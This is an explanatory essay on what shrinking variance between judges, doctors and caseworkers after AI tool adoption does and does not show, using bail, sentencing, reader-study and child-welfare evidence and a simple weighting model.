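# What shrinking variance between decision-makers after AI adoption does and does not show

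## What is between-decider variance, and how is it measured?

Courts, hospitals, welfare agencies and banks divide their cases among many people, and the outcome of a case can depend on who handles it. When an artificial intelligence (AI) tool gives every judge in a court the same prediction about a defendant, the judges' decisions may become more alike. Some observers will welcome that as fairness, and others will suspect that the judges have stopped deciding. Which of them is right depends on what the judges disagreed about before and how that disagreement was measured.

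### Similar defendants, different magistrates

In Harris County, Texas, magistrates set bail in the more serious misdemeanour cases after hearing from the prosecutor and a public defender. They choose either a personal bond, which frees the defendant on a promise to return, or a secured bond, which requires money first. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 21 magistrates using 22,361 decisions from 2020 to the start of 2025. They could not put the same case before two magistrates, so they took a decision and matched it with a similar case from the same magistrate and a similar case from a colleague. They repeated this about a thousand times for each pair of magistrates. Similar cases had the same outcome about 76% of the time when one magistrate decided both, and about 55% when two different magistrates did.

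The gap between those two figures is more informative than either figure alone. Manchanda and colleagues describe 55% as close to random guessing, but the magistrates granted personal bonds in only 17.5% of cases. Two magistrates granting bonds at random at that rate would agree on about 71% of defendants (0.175² + 0.825²), mostly because both would refuse. The observed agreement is lower, which suggests that the sampled pairs do not represent the full caseload. The 76% is probably too high. Before matching, the researchers set aside about 18% of cases because no simple model of the magistrate's habits could reproduce the decision. They checked 100 of these by hand and traced all 100 to form errors, charges outside the county, or details missing from the data, such as the severity of an assault. In some of these cases, therefore, the magistrate had a reason to depart from habit, and leaving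 them out makes each magistrate look more consistent.

### Crediting a difference to the decider

Suppose one magistrate grants personal bonds to 30% of defendants and a colleague to 10%. The first may be more lenient, or may have received milder cases. Random assignment removes the second possibility, apart from luck. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) describes how clerks in some American federal courts assigned cases by drawing judges' names from a deck of cards or pulling envelopes from a spinning hopper. Because the draw doesn't depend on the facts of a case, each judge receives about the same mix of frauds, drug cases and violent crimes. The mix is also about the same for traits that no database records, which statistical adjustment for recorded traits can't guarantee. A lasting difference in average decisions must then come from the judge.

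That difference, the *decider effect*, is how far one decider's average decision departs from that of colleagues with comparable cases. The decider is whoever makes the final decision on a case, such as a judge, doctor, caseworker or loan officer. *Between-decider variance* is the spread of the true decider effects, after researchers remove chance differences between caseloads. If four judges have effects of +10, +5, −5 and −10 percentage points around their court's release rate, the variance is the average of the squared effects, 62.5. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 8 points.

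In practice, cases are not assigned perfectly at random. Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, list several reasons why judges in the same American immigration court may still receive different cases. Some judges are more likely to get certain kinds of case, such as those involving minors. Judges who served in different years could not have been assigned the same cases. Some people already facing removal learn their judge's name before deciding whether to apply for asylum, so a judge's reputation can affect the caseload. Auerbach and Sobel therefore exclude applications from people already facing removal, compare each judge only with colleagues scheduled to be in court on the day of the first hearing, and attribute each case to the judge first assigned to it.

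In Harris County, too, part of the gap between 76% and 55% may come from differences between the magistrates' cases. Manchanda and colleagues trained a program to predict from the facts of a case which magistrate had decided it. Its balanced accuracy was 12.7%, compared with 4.8% for random guessing among the 21 magistrates, so their caseloads do differ somewhat.

Even when cases are assigned by a perfect lottery, luck in small caseloads makes raw averages look more spread out than the deciders really are. A judge who would release half of all defendants in the long run will typically miss that rate by about nine points after 30 cases, and by under two after 1,000. Among twenty identical judges with 30 cases each, the most and least lenient would usually differ by some 30 points. Anderson and colleagues measured this effect in federal sentences from 1986–87. Their index of spread, half the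 expected gap between two judges as a share of the average sentence, was 0.154 on raw averages. When they assigned real sentences to judges at random, so that every judge was identical by design, chance alone still produced an index of about 0.122. A second method, which treated the measured averages as the truth, estimated that chance inflated the index by only 0.038, so the size of the correction depends on the model. The variance of measured averages is roughly the variance of true effects plus the variance of the estimation error, so the usual correction subtracts the error variance. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, give an example from elementary schools, whose estimated effects on test scores have a standard deviation of 0.121 and an average standard error of 0.052. That leaves a true spread of roughly 0.11, the square root of 0.121² − 0.052². Without such a correction,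 a court whose judges hear more cases after it adopts an AI tool will tend to show a smaller spread even if no judge has changed.

### Equal rates and different decisions

Two deciders can have the same average and still decide individual cases differently. For example, two judges might each release 50 of the same 100 defendants, so their release rates are equal and the between-decider variance is zero. They could agree on releasing 30 people and detaining another 30 but disagree about the remaining 40, with each releasing 20 whom the other would detain. *Case-level agreement*, how often different deciders would decide the same case the same way, would then be 60%, and whether the other 40 people were released would depend on which judge they were assigned.

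Averages can understate disagreement whenever deciders differ in which kinds of people they treat strictly, and not in how strict they are overall. In Harris County, models of two magistrates' habits predicted opposite decisions in 94% of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger. If the magistrate who is stricter with younger defendants is also more lenient with older ones, much of that disagreement cancels out in the averages.

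Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, worked out what judges' rates alone can show about how often they disagree. If two judges rule in favour of one side at rates *p* and *q* on the same cases, they disagree in at least |*p* − *q*| of them and at most *p* + *q* or 2 − *p* − *q*, whichever is smaller. For two judges at 50%, the range is 0 to 100%, so the rates give no information about how often they disagree. In Fischman's example from the US Supreme Court, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time in the 2000–2009 terms and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%, so they disagreed in between 33% and 91% of cases. The actual figure, known because the justices vote on the same cases, was 41%. Most courts have no record of judges voting on the same cases. Fischman warns that the ranges before and after a reform will typically overlap,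 in which case a researcher who has only the rates cannot tell whether agreement rose or fell. The same limit applies when the reform is an AI tool.

These distinctions matter in a dispute over American asylum decisions. Earlier researchers had inferred a "refugee roulette" from gaps in grant rates, which ran from 9% to 81% among 23 Los Angeles judges who heard Chinese applicants. Auerbach and Sobel object that gaps in rates do not measure disagreement on cases, and that the judges' caseloads were not comparable. Only the second objection could undermine the inference that the two judges at the extremes disagreed, because by Fischman's lower bound, rates of 9% and 81% on comparable cases would mean disagreement on at least 72% of them. Judges with similar rates could still disagree on many cases. Auerbach and Sobel add that the most extreme pair of judges in a court is a poor guide to the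 typical pair. Their own analysis of applications filed between 2007 and 2014 found limited disparity and "substantial potential agreement". They can call the agreement only "potential" because the estimate rests on assumptions about how different judges would have read evidence that the data do not record.

Measuring agreement directly requires several people to decide the same case. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) gives two examples, panels of judges who rule together and radiologists who read the same X-rays. Researchers can also send identical files to many deciders. In a study from the early 1970s, 50 federal judges received the same case reports, and their proposed sentences for one offender ranged from 3 to 20 years in prison. Anderson and colleagues doubt that judges treat an offender described on paper as seriously as a real one. A third method uses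 decisions that pass through several stages. *Judicial Errors*, an analysis of Canadian refugee appeals, estimates that deciders disagree in at least 17% of cases. That minimum is high, because only 14% of those appeals succeed on average, and two deciders who each approved 14% could disagree on at most 28%.

### Differences that belong to the case

Between-decider variance covers only the differences in decisions caused by who decides. Every judge in a courthouse will give a longer sentence to a man with ten convictions than to a first offender, but that difference comes from the case, so it is excluded. Anderson and colleagues separated these two kinds of difference to study the federal sentencing guidelines.

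The choice spares researchers an argument about which differences between defendants deserve different treatment, but it also means that the variance doesn't reflect faults all the judges share. If all the judges in a court detained people for being homeless, and did so equally often, the variance would be zero. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who are perfectly consistent because they decide every case wrongly in the same way. Adding a third judge who decides every case correctly makes the court less consistent but more accurate.

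Between-decider variance also leaves out each decider's own inconsistency. A magistrate who treats similar defendants differently from one week to the next may still end the year with an average rate. Such inconsistency may explain some of the 24% of same-magistrate pairs in Harris County that ended differently.

### What an AI tool adds

Before a hearing in Harris County, pretrial staff interview the arrested person and recommend for or against a personal bond to the magistrate. An AI tool splits such advice into two parts. The *score* is the tool's numerical prediction or label for a case, such as a 20% chance that the defendant will miss a court date. The *recommendation* is the action that the tool or a rule attaches to the score, such as release for anyone below 25%. An *override* is a final decision that departs from the recommendation, such as detaining the defendant with the 20% score.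 *Adherence* is the share of cases in which a decider's final decision matches the recommendation.

When decision-makers receive advice, it is harder to tell whose judgement a decision reflects. Manchanda and colleagues excluded cases in which pretrial staff had cleared a defendant for release and the magistrate signed the bond without a full hearing, because those outcomes reflected the staff's screening as well as the magistrate's judgement. That exclusion helped to reduce their data from 64,803 cases to 30,159. Where a tool scores every case, researchers have no cases decided without advice to analyse instead.

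Researchers see the outcomes of only some decisions, a problem called *selective outcomes*, which makes it hard to judge whether the decisions were good. They can see whether a released defendant commits a new offence before trial or misses court, but not whether a detained defendant would have done so. In the example of the two judges and 100 defendants, each judge's record would include outcomes only for the 50 people that judge released. It would omit the rest, including the 20 whom only the other judge would have freed. Banks have the same difficulty with applicants they turn down, who never get the chance to repay. A falling error rate among released defendants can therefore mean better selection or merely fewer releases. Researchers need special methods to recover part of the missing information, many of which use random assignment to strict and lenient deciders. The Harris County analysis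 contains no reoffending data, so it can compare magistrates with one another but cannot establish which of them chose better.

If a court gives all its magistrates the same score and the between-decider variance then falls by more than luck and changing caseloads can explain, there are five possible explanations, and several may hold at once. The score may contain information that the magistrates lacked or weighed badly, so that they converge because their decisions have become more accurate. They may be *anchoring*, with the score influencing them more than the information in it justifies. They may be following the score out of *defensive conformity*, because a mistake made with it brings less blame than a mistake made against it. After some years with the tool, *deskilling* may have left them unable to decide well without the score, so they rely on it. Or there may be a *mandate*, a law,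 rule or management practice that requires adherence or discourages overrides, in which case the uniformity reflects the choices of whoever wrote the rule.

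## Does the variance fall when deciders are given an AI tool?

Deciders sometimes make more similar decisions after they receive an AI tool. Doctors who read the same scans in a test often agree more when they can see an AI system's output, but judges who are free to ignore a score continue to differ widely. Hardly any studies have measured the variance between deciders before and after a tool was introduced. The closest attempt, a study of child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania, found no significant change.

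### Doctors reading the same scans

In a reader study, several doctors interpret the same images with and without an AI tool. Researchers often report the doctors' agreement as *kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means the doctors agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 means they agree perfectly.

Hip fractures are hard to see in young children because parts of the joint have not yet turned to bone. Huo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, asked five doctors to read 82 hip X-rays unaided. After a four-week break, the doctors read them again with boxes that an AI model had drawn around suspected fractures. Fleiss kappa, the version of kappa for more than two readers, rose from 0.49 to 0.61. If the doctors diagnosed a fracture in about a third of the images, two of them would have agreed on roughly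 77% of images without the AI and 83% with it.

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the three less experienced doctors. Huo and colleagues scored how well each doctor separated fractured from healthy hips, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the AI tool, the less experienced doctors' average rose from 0.735 to 0.818, while the two senior radiologists, who started above 0.86, each gained about 0.01. In the abstract, Huo and colleagues attribute the rise in kappa to the less experienced doctors, but in the methods they describe a kappa for all five. They describe tests for the change in accuracy but not for the change in kappa, so some of the rise in kappa may be due to chance. Practice may also have contributed, because every doctor did the unaided session first.

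Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, used more readers and more images and found smaller changes. Seventeen radiologists in Singapore read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer, again first without the AI and then with it. With AI, kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.60 among junior residents, from 0.59 to 0.62 among senior residents and from 0.66 to 0.71 among consultants. None of these increases was statistically significant.

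The Singapore results also allow a rough estimate of the share of mammograms that each group of radiologists judged cancerous, based on the cancers it caught, its false alarms and the fact that half the women had cancer. Without AI, the shares were about 29% for senior residents, 31% for junior residents and 36% for consultants. With AI, they were about 34%, 33% and 37%, so the gap between the highest and lowest groups shrank from about seven percentage points to four. Individual radiologists within each group may still have differed as much as before.

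Agreement did not rise in a study of prostate scans. Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, had six doctors rate scans from 100 men on a five-point scale of suspicion. Agreement between them (kappa) was 0.584 without AI and 0.573 with it. The doctors changed only 35 of their 600 ratings after seeing the AI's output, so agreement could not change much. Each doctor saw that output immediately after giving an unaided rating, which may have made them reluctant to revise it. Ponsiglione and colleagues point to an earlier study of the same software in which kappa rose from 0.22 to 0.36 for the higher ratings. The doctors in that study had a break between the two sessions, but they also used an older version of the scale, so the break may not explain the difference.

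All these studies measure case-level agreement in a test rather than decider effects in practice. No patient's treatment depended on the readings, and cancer was far more common among the Singapore mammograms than in ordinary screening. Agreement can also rise without reducing the variance between deciders. If two judges had equal release rates, and a tool led them to release mostly the same people without changing those rates, their agreement would rise but the variance between their rates would stay at zero.

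### Judges who can ignore the score

Most American courts that use risk scores treat them as advice. In 2011 Kentucky made a risk score mandatory in bail decisions. For defendants with low or moderate scores, the default became release without a secured money bond, but judges could overrule it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that if judges had always followed the recommendations, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its starting level. Some judges released more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without a money bond, and others almost none. The median judge did so for 37%.

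Virginia's judges varied widely too. In 2002 the state introduced a score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences, to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison or jail. The strictest judges diverted about 20% of the low-risk group, and the most lenient almost 70%. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of how judges resist such tools, reports that Virginia's judges also differed in how well they understood the score.

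The score did affect sentences. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff, who posed almost the same risk but received different recommendations. Those who narrowly qualified for diversion were six percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of those recommended for diversion. Sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high ones, so the overall incarceration rate did not change. Some judges responded to the recommendation much more than others, and judges appeared to use the score less over time.

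An AI tool can widen the differences between judges if some follow it more often than others. Suppose four judges release 60%, 55%, 45% and 40% of comparable defendants, a standard deviation of about 8 points, and a new tool recommends release for 90%. If every judge follows the tool in a random 30% of cases and otherwise decides as before, their rates become 69%, 65.5%, 58.5% and 55%, and the standard deviation falls to 5.5 points. Now suppose instead that the two lenient judges follow it in a random 60% of cases and the two strict judges ignore it. The judges still follow the tool in 30% of cases on average, but their rates become 78%, 76%, 45% and 40%, and the standard deviation rises from 8 points to about 17.

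The wide spread between judges in Kentucky and Virginia does not show how the tools affected variance. Stevenson and Doleac's 2018 figures include no comparable spread from before the tools arrived, so the variance may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. The judges also worked in different counties, where they saw different defendants and, in parts of Virginia, may have had few alternatives to jail.

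Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found similar variation in the RAND study *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*. When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. High-adherence judges released over three times as many defendants as low-adherence judges, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Judges who departed from a recommendation often gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. Judges' area, age and previous occupation helped predict how often they followed the tool, but half of the variation remained unexplained.

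A judge can have high adherence without responding to the tool. A lenient judge who would have released 70% of low-risk defendants anyway will match 70% of the release recommendations without reading them. Differences in adherence between judges may therefore reflect differences in leniency that predate the tool.

A randomised trial can separate the tool's effect from the judges' existing habits. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history, for every case, but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) covers the first 1,891 cases. Judges released defendants on a signed promise to return, with no payment, in 74.4% of cases with the assessment and 74.8% without it. The average effect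 was near zero, but the variance could still have changed if strict judges became more lenient while lenient judges became stricter. These averages combine all the cases, so they cannot show whether that happened.

Much of this court evidence is old. The Virginia analysis centres on 2000–2004, Kentucky's release figures run from 2010 to about 2015, and the Dane County cases began in 2017. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research published up to 2025 and concluded that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. The newer studies in their review also find frequent overrides, but they focus on why judges override and whether the overrides help, rather than on whether judges have become more alike. Most of the tools are simple formulas that add up points for a few facts about the defendant. The review found only one modern machine-learning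 system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board, so the court studies offer little evidence about how judges would respond to more advanced AI.

### The same people before and after

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether to investigate reports that a child may be at risk of harm. In 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that someone would report the child again or that the child would be placed outside the home. One aim was to make screeners more consistent. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared how often 11 screeners sent cases for investigation, and how accurate those decisions were. All 11 had handled many reports both before and after the change. Consistency across the screeners did not change significantly on either measure.

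This result is weak evidence that the tool had no effect on variance. Eleven people is a small group, and Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that their sample was probably too small to detect changes, particularly for children of different ages or races. The county also changed its rules on when staff had to visit a family at home before deciding, which could have increased or reduced the differences between screeners regardless of the score's effect.

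In a much smaller medical example, the spread increased. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* covers three doctors at a rural medical centre who began using AI to spot polyps during colonoscopies. Before the change, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28%, 30% and 31% of their patients. Afterwards the figures were 30%, 37% and 40%, and the standard deviation rose from 1.2 to 4.1 points. The doctor with the highest initial rate gained nine points and the doctor with the lowest gained two, whereas in the hip study the weaker readers gained most. With a few hundred patients per doctor, chance could explain the differences before the change but does not easily explain those afterwards. However, the study covers only three doctors, and their patients may not have been comparable.

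### Falls without any change in judgement

Measured variance can fall even if deciders judge cases as they did before, for instance because the tool changes which cases reach them. Suppose two judges each release 20% of defendants on serious charges, but one releases 90% of defendants on minor charges and the other releases 50%. If minor charges make up 40% of cases, the judges' overall release rates are 48% and 32%. Once the court uses the tool to clear the minor cases without a hearing, both judges release 20% of the defendants they still see, and the gap disappears. If they had agreed about the minor cases and disagreed about the serious ones, the same change would have widened the gap. Researchers therefore need to compare the same kinds of cases before and after the tool is adopted.

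Cases can also change for reasons unrelated to the tool. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, compared children reported in 2015–16 with children reported between late 2019 and early 2021, after the county had updated its score. By then the mix of cases and county policies had changed, and the COVID-19 pandemic had begun. They also checked reports of abuse, which staff must investigate whatever the score. The share of investigated cases that the county accepted for services fell for these reports as well as for the others, so the score could not explain the whole decline. A study of variance could use the same check. If deciders also converge on decisions for which they have no score, the tool is probably not the main cause.

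Changes in staff can have a similar effect. Suppose four judges release 60%, 55%, 45% and 40% of defendants. If the highest and lowest retire, the standard deviation falls from about 8 points to 5, although the remaining judges' release rates haven't changed. Following the same people over time, as the first Allegheny evaluation did, avoids this problem.

Voluntary adoption creates a different problem. If only the judges at 55% and 45% choose to use the tool, its users will have half the spread of the non-users at 60% and 40%, just as they did before the tool arrived. A fair comparison includes everyone who was offered the tool, whether or not they used it.

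Finally, a tool that saves time may let each decider handle more cases, and larger caseloads shrink the uncorrected spread. In the Singapore study, junior residents took about 50 seconds per mammogram with AI and 70 without it, so they could read 40% more in the same time, though practice may explain some of the gain. Suppose the true release rates of a court's judges average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 50 cases per judge, the observed release rates would typically have a standard deviation of about 8.7 points. With 500 cases per judge, it would be about 5.5 points, more than a third smaller, even though the true spread had not changed.

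## How can the same fall come from opposite causes?

Even if deciders really have become more alike after researchers allow for caseloads, staff changes and the mix of cases, their decisions may have become either better or worse. This is because the size of the fall in variance depends on how closely the deciders follow the score, not on whether the score is right.

### A weighted average

Judges in a hypothetical court estimate the percentage chance that a defendant will miss a court date. Each estimate is the defendant's true risk plus two errors. The first, *b*, is the judge's personal lean, which is the same in every case. A judge with a lean of +2 overestimates risk by two points on average. The second, *e*, such as the effect of a misread file, varies from case to case and averages zero.

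judgement = truth + *b* + *e*

Suppose the judges' leans, *b*, average zero across the court with a variance of 4, and their case-by-case errors, *e*, have a variance of 12. Over many cases *e* averages out, so a judge's decider effect is *b* and the between-decider variance is 4.

The court then gives every judge a score, which equals the truth plus an error of its own, *u*. Each judge combines the two:

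final judgement = (1 − *w*) × judgement + *w* × score

The weight *w* is 0 for a judge who ignores the score and 1 for a judge who copies it. Researchers can measure *w* by asking judges for an estimate before and after they see the score. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives the standard formula, which divides the change in the estimate by the distance between the first estimate and the score. A judge who starts at 30%, sees a score of 20% and settles on 25% has moved half the distance, so *w* is 0.5.

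Putting the pieces together gives:

final judgement = truth + (1 − *w*)*b* + (1 − *w*)*e* + *wu*

Over many comparable cases *e* again averages out. The score's error may not, but all the judges see the same scores, so any average error moves them all by the same amount. Only (1 − *w*)*b* still differs between them. Multiplying a quantity by (1 − *w*) multiplies its variance by (1 − *w*)², so:

between-decider variance with the tool = (1 − *w*)² × Var(*b*)

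With *w* at 0.5, the variance falls from 4 to 1. The score's error does not appear in the formula, so random numbers would produce the same fall if the judges gave them the same weight.

Case-level agreement has the same weakness. Two judges assessing the same defendant see the same score, so its error cancels out of the difference between their estimates. If both judges give the score a weight of 0.5, that difference halves, however accurate the score is.

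Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) relied on the same logic in *(De)Noise*. In their experiment, 643 people estimated the prices of 30 New York apartments and then reviewed their answers. People who saw a statistical model's price predictions changed about 67% of their estimates, compared with 29% for people who had no help. Those who saw the predictions also became more accurate and more consistent with one another. The researchers had expected them to become more consistent, because a tool that steers people towards its advice will "trivially" make them more alike. The gain in accuracy, however, required a model that predicted prices well.

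Another group in the experiment saw no machine prices. The researchers asked its members to reconsider pairs of apartments that they had ranked differently from most people, and they too became more accurate and more consistent. This worked because most people ranked the apartments well. A program trained to predict the majority's choice put pairs in the true order 88.5% of the time. If most people had shared a mistake, the same exercise could have spread that mistake.

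### Better and worse decisions

A common measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the judgement and the truth. Without the tool it is 4 + 12 = 16. With the tool, if the judges' errors and the score's errors are independent, it becomes:

mean squared error = (1 − *w*)² × 16 + *w*² × Var(*u*)

At a weight of 0.5, the first term is 4. In one court, the score's error has a variance of 4, so the second term is 1 and the total is 5. In a second court, the error variance is 64, so the second term is 16 and the total is 20. The between-decider variance falls from 4 to 1 in both courts, but the mean squared error falls by more than two-thirds in the first and rises by a quarter in the second.

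This result limits a well-known argument for reducing "noise", the variability in people's errors. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* that noise and bias, the average error, are equivalent in the mathematics of accuracy. Reducing noise therefore improves accuracy as long as nothing else gets worse. A shared score reduces the judges' separate errors but adds an error they all share. In the second court, the judges' own contribution to the mean squared error falls from 16 to 4, but the score adds 16.

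### How much weight the score deserves

The weight that minimises the mean squared error is the judges' error variance divided by the sum of the two error variances:

best weight = 16 / (16 + Var(*u*))

Bates and Granger proposed this approach in 1969 for combining pairs of forecasts, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). The best weight on the score is 0.8 in the first court, where the score's error variance is a quarter of the judge's, and 0.2 in the second, where it is four times hers. A judge who uses 0.5 in either court is treating the score as equally reliable as her own judgement.

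| | No tool | First court (accurate score) | Second court (inaccurate score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score's error variance | – | 4 | 64 |
| Between-decider variance at *w* = 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean squared error at *w* = 0.5 | 16 | 5 | 20 |
| Best weight | – | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Mean squared error at the best weight | – | 3.2 | 12.8 |
| Between-decider variance at the best weight | – | 0.16 | 2.56 |

The judges in the second court are anchoring, because they give the score two and a half times the best weight. The judges in the first court give their score too little weight. It has already made them much more accurate, and they would converge further if they weighted it correctly. Even the inaccurate score would help judges who gave it the best weight, 0.2, and it does harm only when its weight exceeds 0.4.

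*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) divides the effect of AI advice in a similar way. It starts with the improvement an ideal user would get from the advice, then subtracts the loss from using it badly. In the first court, an ideal user would reduce the mean squared error by 12.8, and underweighting the score loses only 1.8 of that gain. In the second court, an ideal user would reduce the error by 3.2, but overweighting the score adds 7.2, so the judges' mean squared error rises by 4.

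People often give advice too little weight. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that people tended to give their own opinions more weight than an adviser's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. The AI was right in roughly 62% of these disagreements, so people would have done better by always switching than they did by choosing for themselves, which made them right roughly 52% of the time. On tasks like these, a small fall in variance could mean that people are ignoring good advice.

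### When the assumptions fail

So far the score has been right on average. Suppose instead that the first court's score is eight points too low on average and its other errors are unchanged. At a weight of 0.5, it lowers every judge's estimates by four points. The between-decider variance is still 1, but the mean squared error rises by 4², from 5 to 21, which is higher than with no tool.

The calculations also assume that the judges and the score make independent errors. If they rely on the same misleading records, they will tend to be wrong about the same defendants. With *C* as the covariance between their errors, a measure of how far they err together, the best weight becomes:

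best weight = (16 − *C*) / (16 + Var(*u*) − 2*C*)

If the errors in the first court have a correlation of 0.5, *C* is 4 and the mean squared error at a weight of 0.5 is 7 instead of 5. The best weight is then 1, so a judge's own estimate adds nothing useful to the score. The between-decider variance is still 1, because the correlation affects errors on particular cases and not the judges' leans.

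A decision-maker who overlooks the overlap between their evidence and the AI's may become far too confident. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000, with a doctor and an AI that each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one flags a patient and the other's result is unknown, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if the AI only repeats a conclusion from evidence the doctor has already used, the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who mistook that repetition for confirmation might start a treatment that the evidence doesn't justify.

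Real people don't apply a constant weight either. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans to judge from photographs whether people were over 21, before and after an AI gave its view. Participants who were already confident barely changed their estimates when the AI agreed with them and changed them most when it contradicted them. In Yaniv's experiments, people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own opinion. If judges do the same, those with the strongest leans will move a smaller share of the way towards the score, and the variance between deciders will fall by less than the formula predicts.

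The model also depends on there being a truth that researchers can measure. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings with and without AI. Against one set of reference answers, their average accuracy (on a 0 to 1 scale) rose from 0.42 to 0.56 with AI, and the standard deviation between them fell from 0.09 to 0.05. Against a consensus benchmark, accuracy did not measurably improve with AI. The study suggests that the AI may have moved people towards the standard used to train it. Whether that is an improvement depends on which standard is right.

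### When the variance rises

American judges often differ in how closely they follow a score. These differences can raise the between-decider variance even when they are unrelated to the judges' leans. Suppose half the judges in the model ignore the score, half give it a weight of 0.5, and the score averages eight points below the judges' own estimates.

The judges who ignore the score keep their variance of 4. Among those who use it, the variance falls to 1 and the average estimate drops by four points. The average variance within the two groups is 2.5. Each group's average is now two points from the court's overall average, which adds 2² = 4, so the total variance between judges is 6.5. If the score had been less than about 4.9 points below the judges' estimates, the total variance would have fallen.

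A rise in variance is as ambiguous as a fall. If the judges were right on average and the score is eight points too low, the mean squared error rises from 16 to 18.5, assuming the score otherwise errs as in the first court. But if the score is right on average and all the judges had been overestimating risk by eight points, the mean squared error falls from 80 to 50.5. In this second case, the court has become less consistent but more accurate, because half its judges have partly corrected a mistake they all used to make.

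### Five explanations in one model

Each explanation for a fall in variance involves a different part of the model. If the judges have converged because the score made them more accurate, the score's error is small, as in the first court, whereas if they are anchoring, *w* is above the best weight, as in the second.

To include defensive conformity, the model needs a further step in which the judge, having estimated a defendant's risk, decides how much risk is too much. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) describe this choice as a threshold in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. If *c*₁ is how bad it is to detain someone who would have returned, and *c*₂ is how bad it is to release someone who misses court, the judge should detain anyone whose risk is above *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂). A judge who considers the second mistake four times as bad as the first will have a threshold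 of 20%, while one who considers it twice as bad will have a threshold of 33%.

Now suppose the tool recommends detention, and a judge who releases the defendant anyway will face criticism if the defendant misses court. McLaughlin and Spiess add this personal cost to *c*₂. If it is six times *c*₁, the thresholds drop to 1/11 (about 9%) and 1/9 (about 11%). The two judges used to disagree about defendants with risks between 20% and 33%, and now they disagree only about those between 9% and 11%. They have converged without changing their estimates of anyone's risk, and both will detain a defendant with a 15% risk whom both would have released without the personal cost. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that such a cost never reduces adherence to the recommendation, and that it can make advice worse than no advice.

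A mandate can reduce the variance by limiting *b* directly. Suppose half the judges have a lean of +2 and half a lean of −2, which gives a variance of 4. If the chief judge requires each judge's average estimate to be within one point of the court's average, the leans shrink to +1 and −1 and the variance falls to 1. The case-by-case errors remain, so the mean squared error falls only from 16 to 13. If the court introduced its tool in the same month, a researcher could easily credit the tool with a fall that would have happened without it.

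Deskilling increases *e* when the tool is absent. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) presents a model in which AI assistance replaces effort and so erodes skill, with more assistance leading to lower skill in the long run. This result follows from the model's assumptions and is not evidence that deskilling happens in practice. Suppose that several years with the tool have doubled the variance of the judges' unaided case-by-case errors, from 12 to 24. If the tool then breaks down, the judges' mean squared error will be 28, compared with 16 before the court adopted it. Their between-decider variance will be 4, the same as before adoption, because case-by-case errors average out, so it will not reveal the lost skill even while the tool is unavailable.

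Deskilling can also make heavy reliance on the score reasonable. With an accurate score, the best weight for these judges rises from 0.8 to 0.875 because their own estimates are now less reliable. If they use that weight, the variance between them will fall to about 0.06. They will be weighting the score correctly rather than anchoring on it, but they will have become poor at deciding without it.

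Two agencies could therefore both report a fall in between-decider variance from 4 to 1, even though the mean squared error had fallen to 5 in one and risen to 20 in the other. Nobody could tell from the variance alone which agency's error had risen, or which of the five explanations was responsible.

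## Can outcome data show that decisions became more accurate?

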